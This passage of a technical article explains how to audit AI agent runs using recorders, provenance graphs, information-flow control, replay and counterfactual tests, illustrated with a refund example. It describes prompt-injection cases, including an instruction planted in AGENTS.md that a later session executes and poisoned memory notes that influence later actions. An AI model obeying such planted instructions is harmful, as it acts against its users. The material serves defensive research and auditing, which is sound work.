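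AgentLoupe deals with this by labelling files and connections. It gives each independent prompt a number and attaches that number as a label to the process that sent the prompt. When the process writes a file, the file gets the label, and any process that later opens the file inherits it. In the test, the label passed from the agent to the script to the scheduled job, linking the connection to the original request.

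The label is evidence of contact, so a backup program that opened the script would inherit it even if the content made no difference to what the program did. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label with each prompt, but they have not measured how often labels spread too far or not far enough.

Both papers timed the coding agent Claude Code with and without the recorder. The extra running time was:

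| Task | AgentSight, timed by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, timed by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The two teams used different machines and repositories, and one averaged only three runs and the other five. Recording can't make compilation faster, so the −0.1% is noise, and differences of about one percentage point mean little. The jump from −0.1% to 7.7% when AgentLoupe also tracks labels is probably real. An 8% slowdown adds only eight seconds to a 100-second task, which is acceptable for most audits.

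These recorders have other drawbacks. They copy prompts in full, which brings back the privacy problem that OpenTelemetry avoids by default. Someone has to attach them to the right encryption library for each agent. AgentLoupe also caps each piece of captured traffic at about 128 KiB and flags anything it cuts. A recorder in one machine's kernel can log a connection to a payment service, but not what the service then did.

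### Permissions

The logging methods that Wang, Sun and colleagues compared commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and execution context. They record reasoning, permissions and the links between one agent's activity and another's much less consistently. The researchers explain that a recorder can copy a tool call's arguments from the traffic, but the rule that allowed the call may not appear there.

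The refund log can show that the assistant issued a refund and for how much, but not whether the shop had authorised it to approve that amount without a person. OpenTelemetry lists fields for a tool call's name, arguments and result, but none for the authority behind the call. The manager could look up the assistant's current limit, but it may have changed since 7 April. One design in the survey, by Mishra and colleagues, addresses this gap at a shared gateway by attaching to each action a record of who delegated it and under what authorisation.

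### Subagents, memory and outside providers

A harness may save a subagent's run in a separate file, or the subagent may run on another company's server. The main log then contains only the task the subagent received and the text it returned. If the refund assistant asks a subagent to examine the customer's photographs and gets back "fault confirmed", the photographs and the subagent's tool calls are stored elsewhere, if at all. The trace ID can connect the two logs only if the harness passes it on and the subagent's system records it. An operating-system recorder can follow subagents that run on the same machine. Zheng and colleagues used theirs on six subagents working on one codebase and found that some were waiting on each other because of locked files.

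Memory creates the same problem across sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on information saved in earlier sessions. A false note planted in one conversation can affect an action weeks later. If the staff memo were a note the assistant had written to itself in February, a perfect log of 7 April would contain the note's words but not the conversation that produced them. The auditor would need the February log and a reference to it in the note.

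Bao and colleagues tested a case like this, in which an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read when they start. In a later session, a different run read the file and executed a command the user had not asked for. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the label on the file. This method works for memory in local files, but the labels cannot carry over when a note is stored in a database on somebody else's server.

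When the model is run by an outside provider, the recorder can capture only what the harness and the provider send each other. The provider turns the request into tokens, may add instructions, and may return only a summary of the model's reasoning. Some providers also store the conversation, so the harness may send just the customer's newest message and an ID. The record of that request would then omit the earlier messages, even though they were part of the model's input. The recorder also relies on the provider to identify the model that responded, because the harness copies that field from the provider's reply.

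## Linking the steps into a provenance graph

The refund's span tree does not show that the number 34 passed from the date tool to the second model call. The timestamps don't show this either, because they would be the same if the harness had discarded the number. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes, in which a log shows that an agent fetched a web page and later called an email tool. The recipient's address may have come from the user, the model, or an instruction that an attacker planted in the page, and the order of events would be the same in all three cases.

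A provenance graph adds the missing links between the inputs, steps and results of a run. These are the graph's nodes, and each link has a type that specifies how two nodes are related. Wang and colleagues put times on the nodes instead of having a "came after" link type, so that nobody mistakes order for dependence. If two steps have no link between them, nobody has established a dependence, but one may still exist.

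### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the PROV vocabulary, which has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a number or a printed book. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so both the shop and its assistant are agents. The main links are *used* (from an activity to an entity), *was generated by* (from an entity to an activity) and *was derived from* (from one entity to another). They point back in time, from a result towards its sources.

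W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) uses the example of a newspaper chart of crime figures that a blogger, Betty, thinks contains an error. One activity used a government dataset and a list of regions to generate figures for each region, and another used those figures to generate the chart. Both activities link to Derek, who acted on behalf of a chart company. The newspaper, the chart company and the government each supplied part of this record, and the parts connect because they refer to the same entities. Betty can therefore check the dataset, the regional figures and the chart separately.

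The refund run fits the same pattern:

| Activity | Used | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The customer's files | Copies of the order record and the staff memo |
| First model call | Request, policy, order record, memo | A call to the date tool with "4 March" |
| Date tool | "4 March", the current date | 34 |
| Second model call | Request, policy, order record, memo, the tool call, 34 | Approval "because the item is faulty" |

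A harness that stores full inputs and outputs can produce every row automatically. The manager can start at the approval and follow the links back to the number 34, then the date, then the order record. The links also lead back to the memo.

The approval step may have used the memo without the approval being derived from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but people would not normally call the picture derived from the paint. Derivation also requires the input to have some influence on the output during the activity. PROV can record that the memo influenced the approval, but it doesn't specify how to determine whether it did.

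PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues published in 2025, extends PROV to AI agents. According to Wang and colleagues, it adds prompts, responses, decisions, tool interactions and the surrounding workflow. Users can then query a model call in the same graph as the data processing before and after it. The paint problem remains because a *used* link to a prompt covers the whole prompt.

### An algebra for database queries

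Researchers can trace exactly how a database query derived a result, because the query specifies what it does with each row. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) gave every input row its own variable and had the query compute an expression in those variables for each result. The query multiplies the expressions of rows it combines, and adds the expressions for different ways of reaching the same result.

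Suppose the shop runs an ordinary database query for customers who are owed a refund, and this customer qualifies in two ways. The customer's fault report, $a$, together with the policy's 90-day clause, $c$, is enough. So is a recall notice, $b$, that entitles every buyer of this model to a refund. The provenance of the claim "this customer is owed a refund" is

$$a\cdot c + b.$$

To see what happens if the shop discards the fault report, set $a$ to 0 and the others to 1:

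| Documents withdrawn | Calculation | Ways left to reach the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1·1 + 1 | 2 |
| Fault report ($a$) | 0·1 + 1 | 1 |
| Recall notice ($b$) | 1·1 + 0 | 1 |
| Fault report and recall notice | 0·1 + 0 | 0 |

The claim survives the loss of $a$, because $0\cdot c + b = b$, and it also survives the loss of $b$ or $c$ alone. An auditor who removed one document at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, as with the two boat tours, but the expression shows which combinations matter.

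A plain list of contributing documents would lose this information. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results depend on the input rows $r$ and $s$, so their lists are identical, but their expressions are $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$. (The term $2r^2$ means that there are two ways to get the result using row $r$ twice.) If $r$ turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 reduces the first expression to 0 and the second to $2s^2$, so only the second result stands. According to lecture slides from Northeastern DataLab, which draw on a 2017 talk by Tannen, tracking only joint use is basically like keeping a log, and reasoning about trust requires tracking alternatives as well.

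The variables can also take values other than 0 and 1. Green and colleagues proved that computing the expression once and substituting values later gives the same answer as running the query on rows that carried those values from the start. One stored expression can therefore be used to count copies of a row, check who may see a result, or work out what remains after a source is discredited. The proof requires addition and multiplication to follow the usual rules of arithmetic, but it doesn't require subtraction. A structure with these properties is called a commutative semiring.

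The lack of subtraction limits which queries these expressions can describe. If a refund query excludes anyone who has already had a refund, deleting a row from the table of past refunds can add a customer to the result. Setting a variable to 0 in a sum of products can never add a customer. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which applies provenance expressions to data policies for AI agents, notes that there is still no universally accepted form for queries with exclusions or for recursive queries.

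### Where the algebra breaks

A language model reads its whole context, and there is no query plan to show which parts it combined. Here $q$ is the customer's request, $p$ the policy, $o$ the order record and $m$ the memo. The first model call read all four, so the only safe annotation for its output is $q\cdot p\cdot o\cdot m$. That output was the argument "4 March", so the date tool's result, 34, inherits the same annotation, even though the date is plainly in the order record. The second model call read the same four items and the 34. Repeated factors change nothing when the values are 0 and 1, so the approval's annotation is also $q\cdot p\cdot o\cdot m$.

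Every result in the run now has the same expression, so the manager learns only what was in the context. Setting $m$ to 0 makes the approval 0. For a database query, that would mean the result disappears without the memo. Here it means only that the record can't guarantee the approval without the memo, and the assistant might well have approved anyway. The annotation also has no variable for what the model learned in training, which might include that faulty items usually get 90 days.

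*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) looks for a smaller annotation. Given a text $T$ and a question $Q$ that a model answers with $A$, it accepts a part $P$ of the text as provenance if the same model, reading only $P$, gives an equivalent answer. The whole text trivially qualifies if the model answers consistently, so the paper also defines minimal versions. For the refund, the request, policy, order record and 34 would qualify if the assistant still approved it after seeing only those. This would show that the memo was unnecessary, but not that it had no effect in the original run. A different part of the context, with the memo but without the fault report, might also qualify.

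*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem, which it attributes to Siddiqui and colleagues. After finding the messages that appear to have influenced a response, the system generates a new response from those messages alone and delivers that instead. An annotation based only on those messages is then true of the delivered response, because the model didn't read the others when writing it. The omitted messages can still influence the response by affecting which messages are selected, but the model can't copy anything from them.

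### Nine relations, and who made the link

Since a model call doesn't reveal its own dependencies, it helps to know for each link in a graph what someone would have to do to establish it. Wang and colleagues sort nine relations into four families on this basis:

| Family | Relations | How to establish a link | In the refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Read the log | The second model call used the memo |
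| Derivation | Derive | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other | The tool's argument "4 March" derives from the order record |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Change or remove the source and run again | Whether the approval depended on the memo is unknown |
| Semantic | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Compare the contents | The fault report and the policy support the refund |

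Update means that a new version replaces an old one in the same place, such as a memory note under the same key. Trigger means that one item caused a step to happen, while Depend-on means that it affected how the step was carried out, such as which arguments were used. Contradict is symmetrical, while Invalidate marks one item as no longer usable from a certain time. For example, if an inspector later finds that the returned item works, the inspector's report invalidates the claim that it was faulty. The claim stays in the graph, along with any link showing that the approval depended on it, because an auditor needs to see that the shop acted on the claim.

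PROV has no counterpart to Support or Contradict. Its relations describe how things came about and never compare what two documents say.

Links also differ in origin. The harness records *instrumented* links while the agent runs, a person or model assigns *inferred* links afterwards, and the agent asserts *declared* links. Use and Generate are always instrumented. Depend-on is always inferred, because a log can't show what would have happened otherwise. Trigger can be instrumented when the harness starts a step in response to an event, such as retrying after an error. Support is inferred if a judge assigns it and declared if the agent does. When the assistant writes "because the item is faulty", it declares a link from the fault report to the approval.

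The graph already has a Use link from the second model call to the memo, but the memo doesn't support the approval. If a test showed that the approval depended on the memo, Wang and colleagues would record Use and Depend-on but not Support, because the memo influenced the approval without justifying it. Conversely, a repair shop's report in a folder that the search never opened might strongly support the refund, but it had no influence on the decision.

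More detailed logging produces more instrumented links, but it can't produce Depend-on or Support links. Wang and colleagues therefore advise logging at the level of steps and using the rest of the budget to make recorded executions rerunnable and to write a procedure for judging support. This advice is sound as long as the step-level log contains the full inputs. With OpenTelemetry's default settings it doesn't, so the execution couldn't be rerun.

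### Following labels through a run

Security researchers encountered the same problem with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. To stop the agent from acting on those instructions, a system can label data and keep the labels attached as the data moves, a technique called information-flow tracking. AgentLoupe does this in the operating system by labeling files and connections, but in an agent the labels have to pass through the model.

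Costa and colleagues built an agent harness called Fides that does this. Each piece of data has a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality. When data combine, the result gets the more restrictive label, so anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted. Confidentiality labels can be sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The policy requires consequential tool calls, such as sending an email to an outside address, to be trusted.

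At a model call, Fides uses the safe annotation, so the response inherits the labels of everything in the context. Costa and colleagues say this is because labels can't be propagated precisely through a language model. A single untrusted web page in the context would then block every consequential action for the rest of the session. Fides avoids this by keeping the page out of the context. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the content.

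The shop could use this to keep staff memos out of refund decisions. The harness would label the memos as unfit for that purpose and hide them in variables, so the model would decide without reading them, as it would if the shop split the task into calls that never receive the memo. This would not show whether the memo affected the disputed run of 7 April.

When the model needs information from a hidden text, Fides can call a separate, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. If the format is yes or no, each answer lets the hidden text influence the rest of the run by at most one bit, and a policy may allow this.

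Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with prompt injections. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the set. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including Fides, so the labels protect against attacks only when a policy check acts on them. With checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With checks off, Fides's added components lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent. These models are from 2024, and the drop may be smaller with current ones.

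The formal guarantee covers explicit flows, in which data move directly from one place to another. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent contacts a courier only when a confidential file says that a customer is important, the courier can infer that the customer is important without receiving any text from the file. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read something secret. The tracking also depends on correct initial labels. If someone wrongly labels the staff memos as trusted, that error will carry through to the end.

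CaMeL goes further in separating the plan from the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a Python program fixing the order of steps and tool calls, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data but can't change that order. Another layer tracks which values depend on which and checks policies at each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with Fides because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. CaMeL is attractive to auditors because most of its dependency record comes from a program, as in the systems whose record is the computation itself. However, the output of each call to the quarantined model still depends on everything that model read. The design is also better suited to tasks whose steps can be planned before reading the data, such as "Send my last three emails to Priya,"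 than to tasks like "do today's tasks on my to-do list," which require reading the list first.

Fides and CaMeL act during a run, while NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), audits a run afterwards and looks for influence that survives a change of wording. For example, an agent may summarise a malicious page, save the summary to memory and act on it in a later session, when none of the original words remain. The paper's test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios from 20 open-source agent frameworks. Attacker-controlled content reaches or influences a sensitive tool call in half of them, so a tracker that flagged everything, as the safe annotation tends to, would be right only half the time. The labels record whether the content had an influence, which is more useful for provenance than whether the action was harmful.

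These methods are weakest at handling memory. Ding and colleagues list five rules for how an agent should revise, summarise and reuse stored information, one of which is to preserve its provenance. Wang and colleagues found that most of the memory systems they reviewed don't keep this history themselves. Security tools like Fides and NeuroTaint observe these systems from outside, but they recover only how the current run used a stored note, not where the note came from.

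### Citations as declared links

Many assistants cite sources in their answers. Each citation is a declared link that the model generated as text, in the same way as the statement beside it, although readers often take it as a record of where the statement came from.

Suppose the refund message ends with "see Refund policy, section 2". Someone could check whether section 2 gives 90 days for faulty items. If it explains how to pack a return instead, Wang and colleagues would call the link a citation error, meaning that the agent cited a source that doesn't support the claim. The opposite problem is an attribution gap, where a source supports the claim but the agent doesn't cite it. The message has such a gap because it never mentions the order record, which contains the fault report.

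Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to automate the first kind of check for the medical references that models give. In Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, a cited source may be relevant to a statement without supporting it. RAGAS, a widely used method for scoring answers that draw on retrieved documents, can miss this because it splits an answer into statements and checks each against all the retrieved text together. An answer could therefore get a perfect score even if every citation were attached to the wrong passage.

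A citation can support a claim and still misrepresent how the model produced it. A model trained on thousands of refund policies could write "90 days" without relying on section 2, then cite section 2 because it fits. Detecting this takes an experiment, such as changing the number in section 2 and checking whether the answer changes to match, because comparing the two texts would show only that they agree.

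This matters less to a customer who only wants to know whether the 90-day rule exists, since they can follow the citation and read the rule. But an auditor can't use the citation to predict what will happen when the shop changes section 2 to 60 days, because an assistant that never relied on the section may go on approving refunds at day 80. The audit record should therefore mark the citation as declared, and add an inferred link only after someone has tested it.

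### Testing the whole chain

Nobody has yet measured how well a complete provenance graph matches a run. Wang and colleagues catalogue 25 benchmark entries, and none covers the full chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and its effects. Retrieval benchmarks label which evidence supports which claim but don't include tool calls or memory. Security benchmarks include tool calls and attacks but don't label the evidence for individual claims. The researchers expanded the catalogue from 15 starting works they chose and coded it without an independent second coder, so they may have missed something. The gap is plausible, though, because separate groups built these benchmarks for different purposes.

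Accuracy on the final task is a poor substitute. If an agent would retrieve a poisoned memory note only for a few targeted questions, a defence may block the note every time and leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

Scoring the graph is hard because one run can have several defensible graphs. Annotators may disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency, or whether an observation triggered a step that the agent had already planned. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, or scoring links one by one and giving less weight to those that annotators dispute. In either case, they want separate scores for instrumented links, which anyone can check against the log, and inferred links, which are judgements. They also consider scoring against the smallest graph that still explains the output. That would end the disputes about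 unnecessary passages, but where either of two inputs was enough, it would drop one, so only one boat tour would remain in the BayTours example.

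## Replaying a run and testing what affected the output

To find out whether the approval depended on the staff memo, the manager has to run the assistant again without the memo. The comparison is meaningful only if the shop can also replay the original run from its stored inputs and settings.

### What the shop has to store

| Item | In the refund run | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
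| Model version | model-a-0312 | The provider may answer with a newer model |
| Exact input to each call | Instructions, policy, messages, memo, tool definitions | The replay tests a different question |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 | Approvals become more or less frequent |
| Seed, the number that fixes the random draws | Rarely stored | Each replay draws different tokens |
| Tool results | 34 | On 7 May the date tool returns 64 |
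| Outside state | The shop's database on 7 April | A search finds records that someone has since edited |

With this record, the shop could play the run back. Whenever the harness reaches a model or tool call, it returns the stored result instead of making the call, so playback always ends in the same approval and never issues a second refund. An engineer can use playback to look for bugs in the harness, but it can't show what effect the memo had on the approval, because the model never runs. To test that, the shop would have to execute the run again with new model and tool calls. The model would then respond to whatever the shop had changed, but live tools would also act on real systems, and a live payment tool would pay the customer twice.

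To test whether the memo affected the output, the shop has to remove the memo, call the model again and reuse the stored tool results. This fails if the model makes a tool call it didn't make on 7 April. If it looks up the customer's earlier refunds, for example, the log has no result to return, and the shop needs a copy of its database from that day.

Such copies can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each of 24 snapshots five times and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.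 The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 matched. An auditor would have missed the error by comparing the replays only with each other, or by checking only the final outcome, which was the same every time.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Replaying the model is harder than replaying the tools because its output can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and makes no random draws. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always identical.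 Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4:

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1230 + 4 \;\to\; 1230$$

$$1230 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1230 + 8 \;\to\; 1240$$

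In the first line, 1234 rounds down to 1230 twice. In the second, 1238 rounds up. Graphics chips keep more digits, but a forward pass involves a huge number of additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of addition usually varies because the batch size varies, not because a chip's cores finish at unpredictable times, as engineers often assumed. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every bit came out the same. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch and chooses its kernels to suit the batch's size. (A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, unrelated to the kernels of Lean and Linux.) With few requests, a fast kernel may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial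 sums, whereas with many requests it may give each sum to a single core. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the results look random to them.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results from ordinary software by fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the division of the model among chips, and the batch size. The exceptions were kernels for some compressed models that let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Batch size affected the results, but the content of the other requests in the batch never did.

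Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts. An expert may have limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on what other customers have sent (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). An exact replay might then require the other customers' requests, which the shop has no right to see.

Above temperature 0, a replay also needs the seed. A common sampling method picks the token with the largest value of

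$$u_i + \tau g_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the token's score, $\tau$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number determined by the seed. Restoring the seed restores every $g_i$, which leaves only the rounding differences. When Karvonen and colleagues shared seeds between two separately run copies of a model, over 98% of tokens matched, which is close enough to help catch a provider that has substituted another model.

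### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. With the first versions, 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 in Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test. These versions also slowed other users' requests. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer could cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

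Making output reproducible now slows generation much less than it did. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that much of the variation comes from the server switching between them. Their system fixes the choice of kernels in advance, tuned to the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM from keeping the shape of the batch fixed, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* reports an overhead below 5% for the company's newer kernels. With overheads this low, a provider could offer reproducible output for regulated uses, but a shop that rents its model can't turn it on itself.

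Detent's outputs match only within one deployment with one set of fixed choices. If the provider retunes the system for new traffic, an auditor needs the old choices to replay an old run. Cankaya's alternative leaves the kernels unchanged and records the batch size, which adds one integer to the log for each forward pass.

Exact replay matters less for decisions than for wording. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an unmodified SGLang server, a Qwen model's text changed on 790 of 1,319 maths problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. A replay that matches every bit confirms that the stored inputs and settings were enough to produce the approval, but because the memo was one of those inputs, the manager still can't tell what effect it had.

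### Removing the memo

The test itself has five steps:

1. Restore the run to a point before the decision.
2. Remove or change one item and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the assistant many times until it decides.
4. Do the same, equally often, with nothing changed.
5. Compare how often each version approves.

Step 4 is necessary even though the shop already knows that the assistant approved, because the assistant may sometimes refuse even with the memo, and restoring the run may itself affect the outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the unchanged version a placebo and subtract its success rate from that of the edited version.

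Suppose the assistant approves in 18 of 20 runs with the memo and 9 of 20 without it. The difference is 0.90 − 0.45, or 45 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.13,$$

so a rough 95% interval runs from 20 to 70 points. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives 16 to 65. If the memo had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 6 times in 1,000. The shop can be fairly confident that the memo raises the approval rate, but it doesn't know by how much. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the width of the interval.

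These rates describe what the assistant tends to do, but the dispute is about one run. If the rates are exact, then out of 100 runs that differ only in their random draws, 90 would approve with the memo and 45 would approve without it. At most 45 of the 90 would therefore have approved anyway, so at least 45 needed the memo. Only 55 runs would refuse without the memo, so at most 55 needed it. The chance that the approval on 7 April depended on the memo is therefore between 50% (45/90) and 61% (55/90). Rerunning without the memo from the original seed wouldn't show whether it did, because the model's text would soon differ and the same random numbers would then apply to different words.

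The result also depends on where the replay starts. The memo was in the input to both model calls. If the shop restarts from the second call, it measures only the memo's effect on the final decision. If it restarts from the first, it also measures any effect on what the assistant chose to look up.

### Causes that hide each other

Removing one item at a time fails when either of two items would have been enough, as with the two boat tours. Suppose the approval rates had been these instead:

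| | Fault report in the input | Fault report removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memo in the input | 90% | 90% |
| Memo removed | 90% | 10% |

Removing just one of the two items changes nothing, so their effect shows only when both are removed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which applies this kind of test to the steps of a run, handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could have been added. The memo raises the rate from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 points, if it is added first, and has no effect if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 40 points. The fault report has the same value.

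The Shapley value can reveal a backup cause, but it doesn't show whether two items are backups for each other or work independently. If the two items had worked independently, each raising the rate by 40 points, their values would also have been 40 and 40. An auditor should therefore report the rates for all four combinations of the two items where possible. Ten items have 1,024 combinations, so this is practical only when a few items are suspected.

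### Edits that create an unrealistic input

Deleting the memo can leave references to it elsewhere in the input. The system instructions might say "consult the staff memo", or the assistant might have mentioned the memo in its first reply. The model then receives an input that would never occur at the shop, and any change in its behaviour may be due to that inconsistency. It is safer to replace the memo with a mundane one of the same length, perhaps about the customer's preferred delivery times. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list such length-matched replacements as one of four kinds of edit that researchers make to an agent's history.

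The replacement should also appear in the same place as the original text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which other researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after this change. A shop that moved the memo's text into the customer's message would therefore also be testing the effect of changing the speaker.

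An edited history can also conflict with the state of the outside world. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and a researcher edits the mistake out of its history, the file is still missing when the agent resumes. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to restart from before it happened, or restore the file as well as editing the history.

### Finding the step that made a run fail

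Developers ask the same causal question when an agent fails after dozens of steps and they need to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made this a research problem and introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its labels identify the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%. As *DCFA* (2026) notes in comparing the two datasets, the task in TRAIL, also from 2025, is to find every error in a run. This differs from finding the decisive error because many errors do no harm.

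Part of the difficulty was that Who&When's logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with full inputs and outputs, and tested models from 2024 and 2025 on it. The best method that only read the logs found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. When the researchers withheld the inputs and the descriptions of the system, its step accuracy fell to 17%. Letting a method rerun parts of the failed run raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

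Experts set the labels in both datasets by reading logs, and they don't always agree. For TraceElephant, before the experts discussed the unclear cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A run can also contain several steps that fit the definition of a decisive error, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges.

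Some of the disagreement is about responsibility, which no experiment can resolve. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Under the earliest-step rule, the first agent is responsible, but Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the run was still recoverable until the check failed.

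Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to any label that comes only from reading a finished transcript, because it can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Later datasets establish the cause by experiment, in different ways:

| Dataset or method | How researchers established the cause |
| --- | --- |
| Who&When, TraceElephant | Experts read the logs |
| AgenTracer | Researchers replayed failed runs with changes, and planted errors in runs |
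| Who&When Pro | Researchers replayed the start of a successful run, then planted one error |
| ReplayRCA | Researchers replaced one action in a failed run and let the agent continue |

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes how other researchers trained AgenTracer to find the decisive step, starting from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and using about 2,500 labelled failures. Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels, and its creators know where each error is because they planted it. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make unprompted, or of a different kind.

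ReplayRCA uses natural failures without labels. In its tasks, an agent issues refunds and cancels orders in the simulated back office of an online retailer, under policies full of traps, such as an outdated version of the refund rules. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every recorded tool result is reproduced byte for byte, and makes the replacement. The original agent then continues from that point in five separate runs. The score is the success rate of these runs minus that of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action.

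Across 62 failures, the highest-scoring of 13 current models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. The gaps between models were too small for Canale and Soulis to rank them reliably, and 5 of the failures were not repaired by any model. Other researchers had found that the shortcut of always naming the last step scored 67% to 96% on the suites they examined. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step in ReplayRCA, its score fell by 17.1 points.

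A model gets credit in the score for any change that repairs the run, even if the original error happened at a different step. If the agent read the outdated policy at step 10, a model could get full credit by having the agent open the current policy at step 40. Either answer is acceptable to a developer who wants working refunds, but an auditor who has to say where the run went wrong needs step 10.

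### Documents in the training data

Removing the memo tests the effect of one item in the context, but the assistant's habits came from its training. In the invented test, it approved 9 of 20 requests without the memo, and some of those approvals may reflect web pages about how shops treat faulty goods. Testing directly whether the output would have changed without a given page in the training data would mean retraining the model without that page, which is far too expensive for a large model.

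Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Training searches for weights that minimise the average loss, a number that is high when the model gives the training texts low probability. Removing one document $z$ from $n$ shifts that minimum slightly. The estimated change in the weights $w$ is

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient, which measures how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each weight, and $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. From $\Delta w$ one can estimate how much more or less likely a particular output would become.

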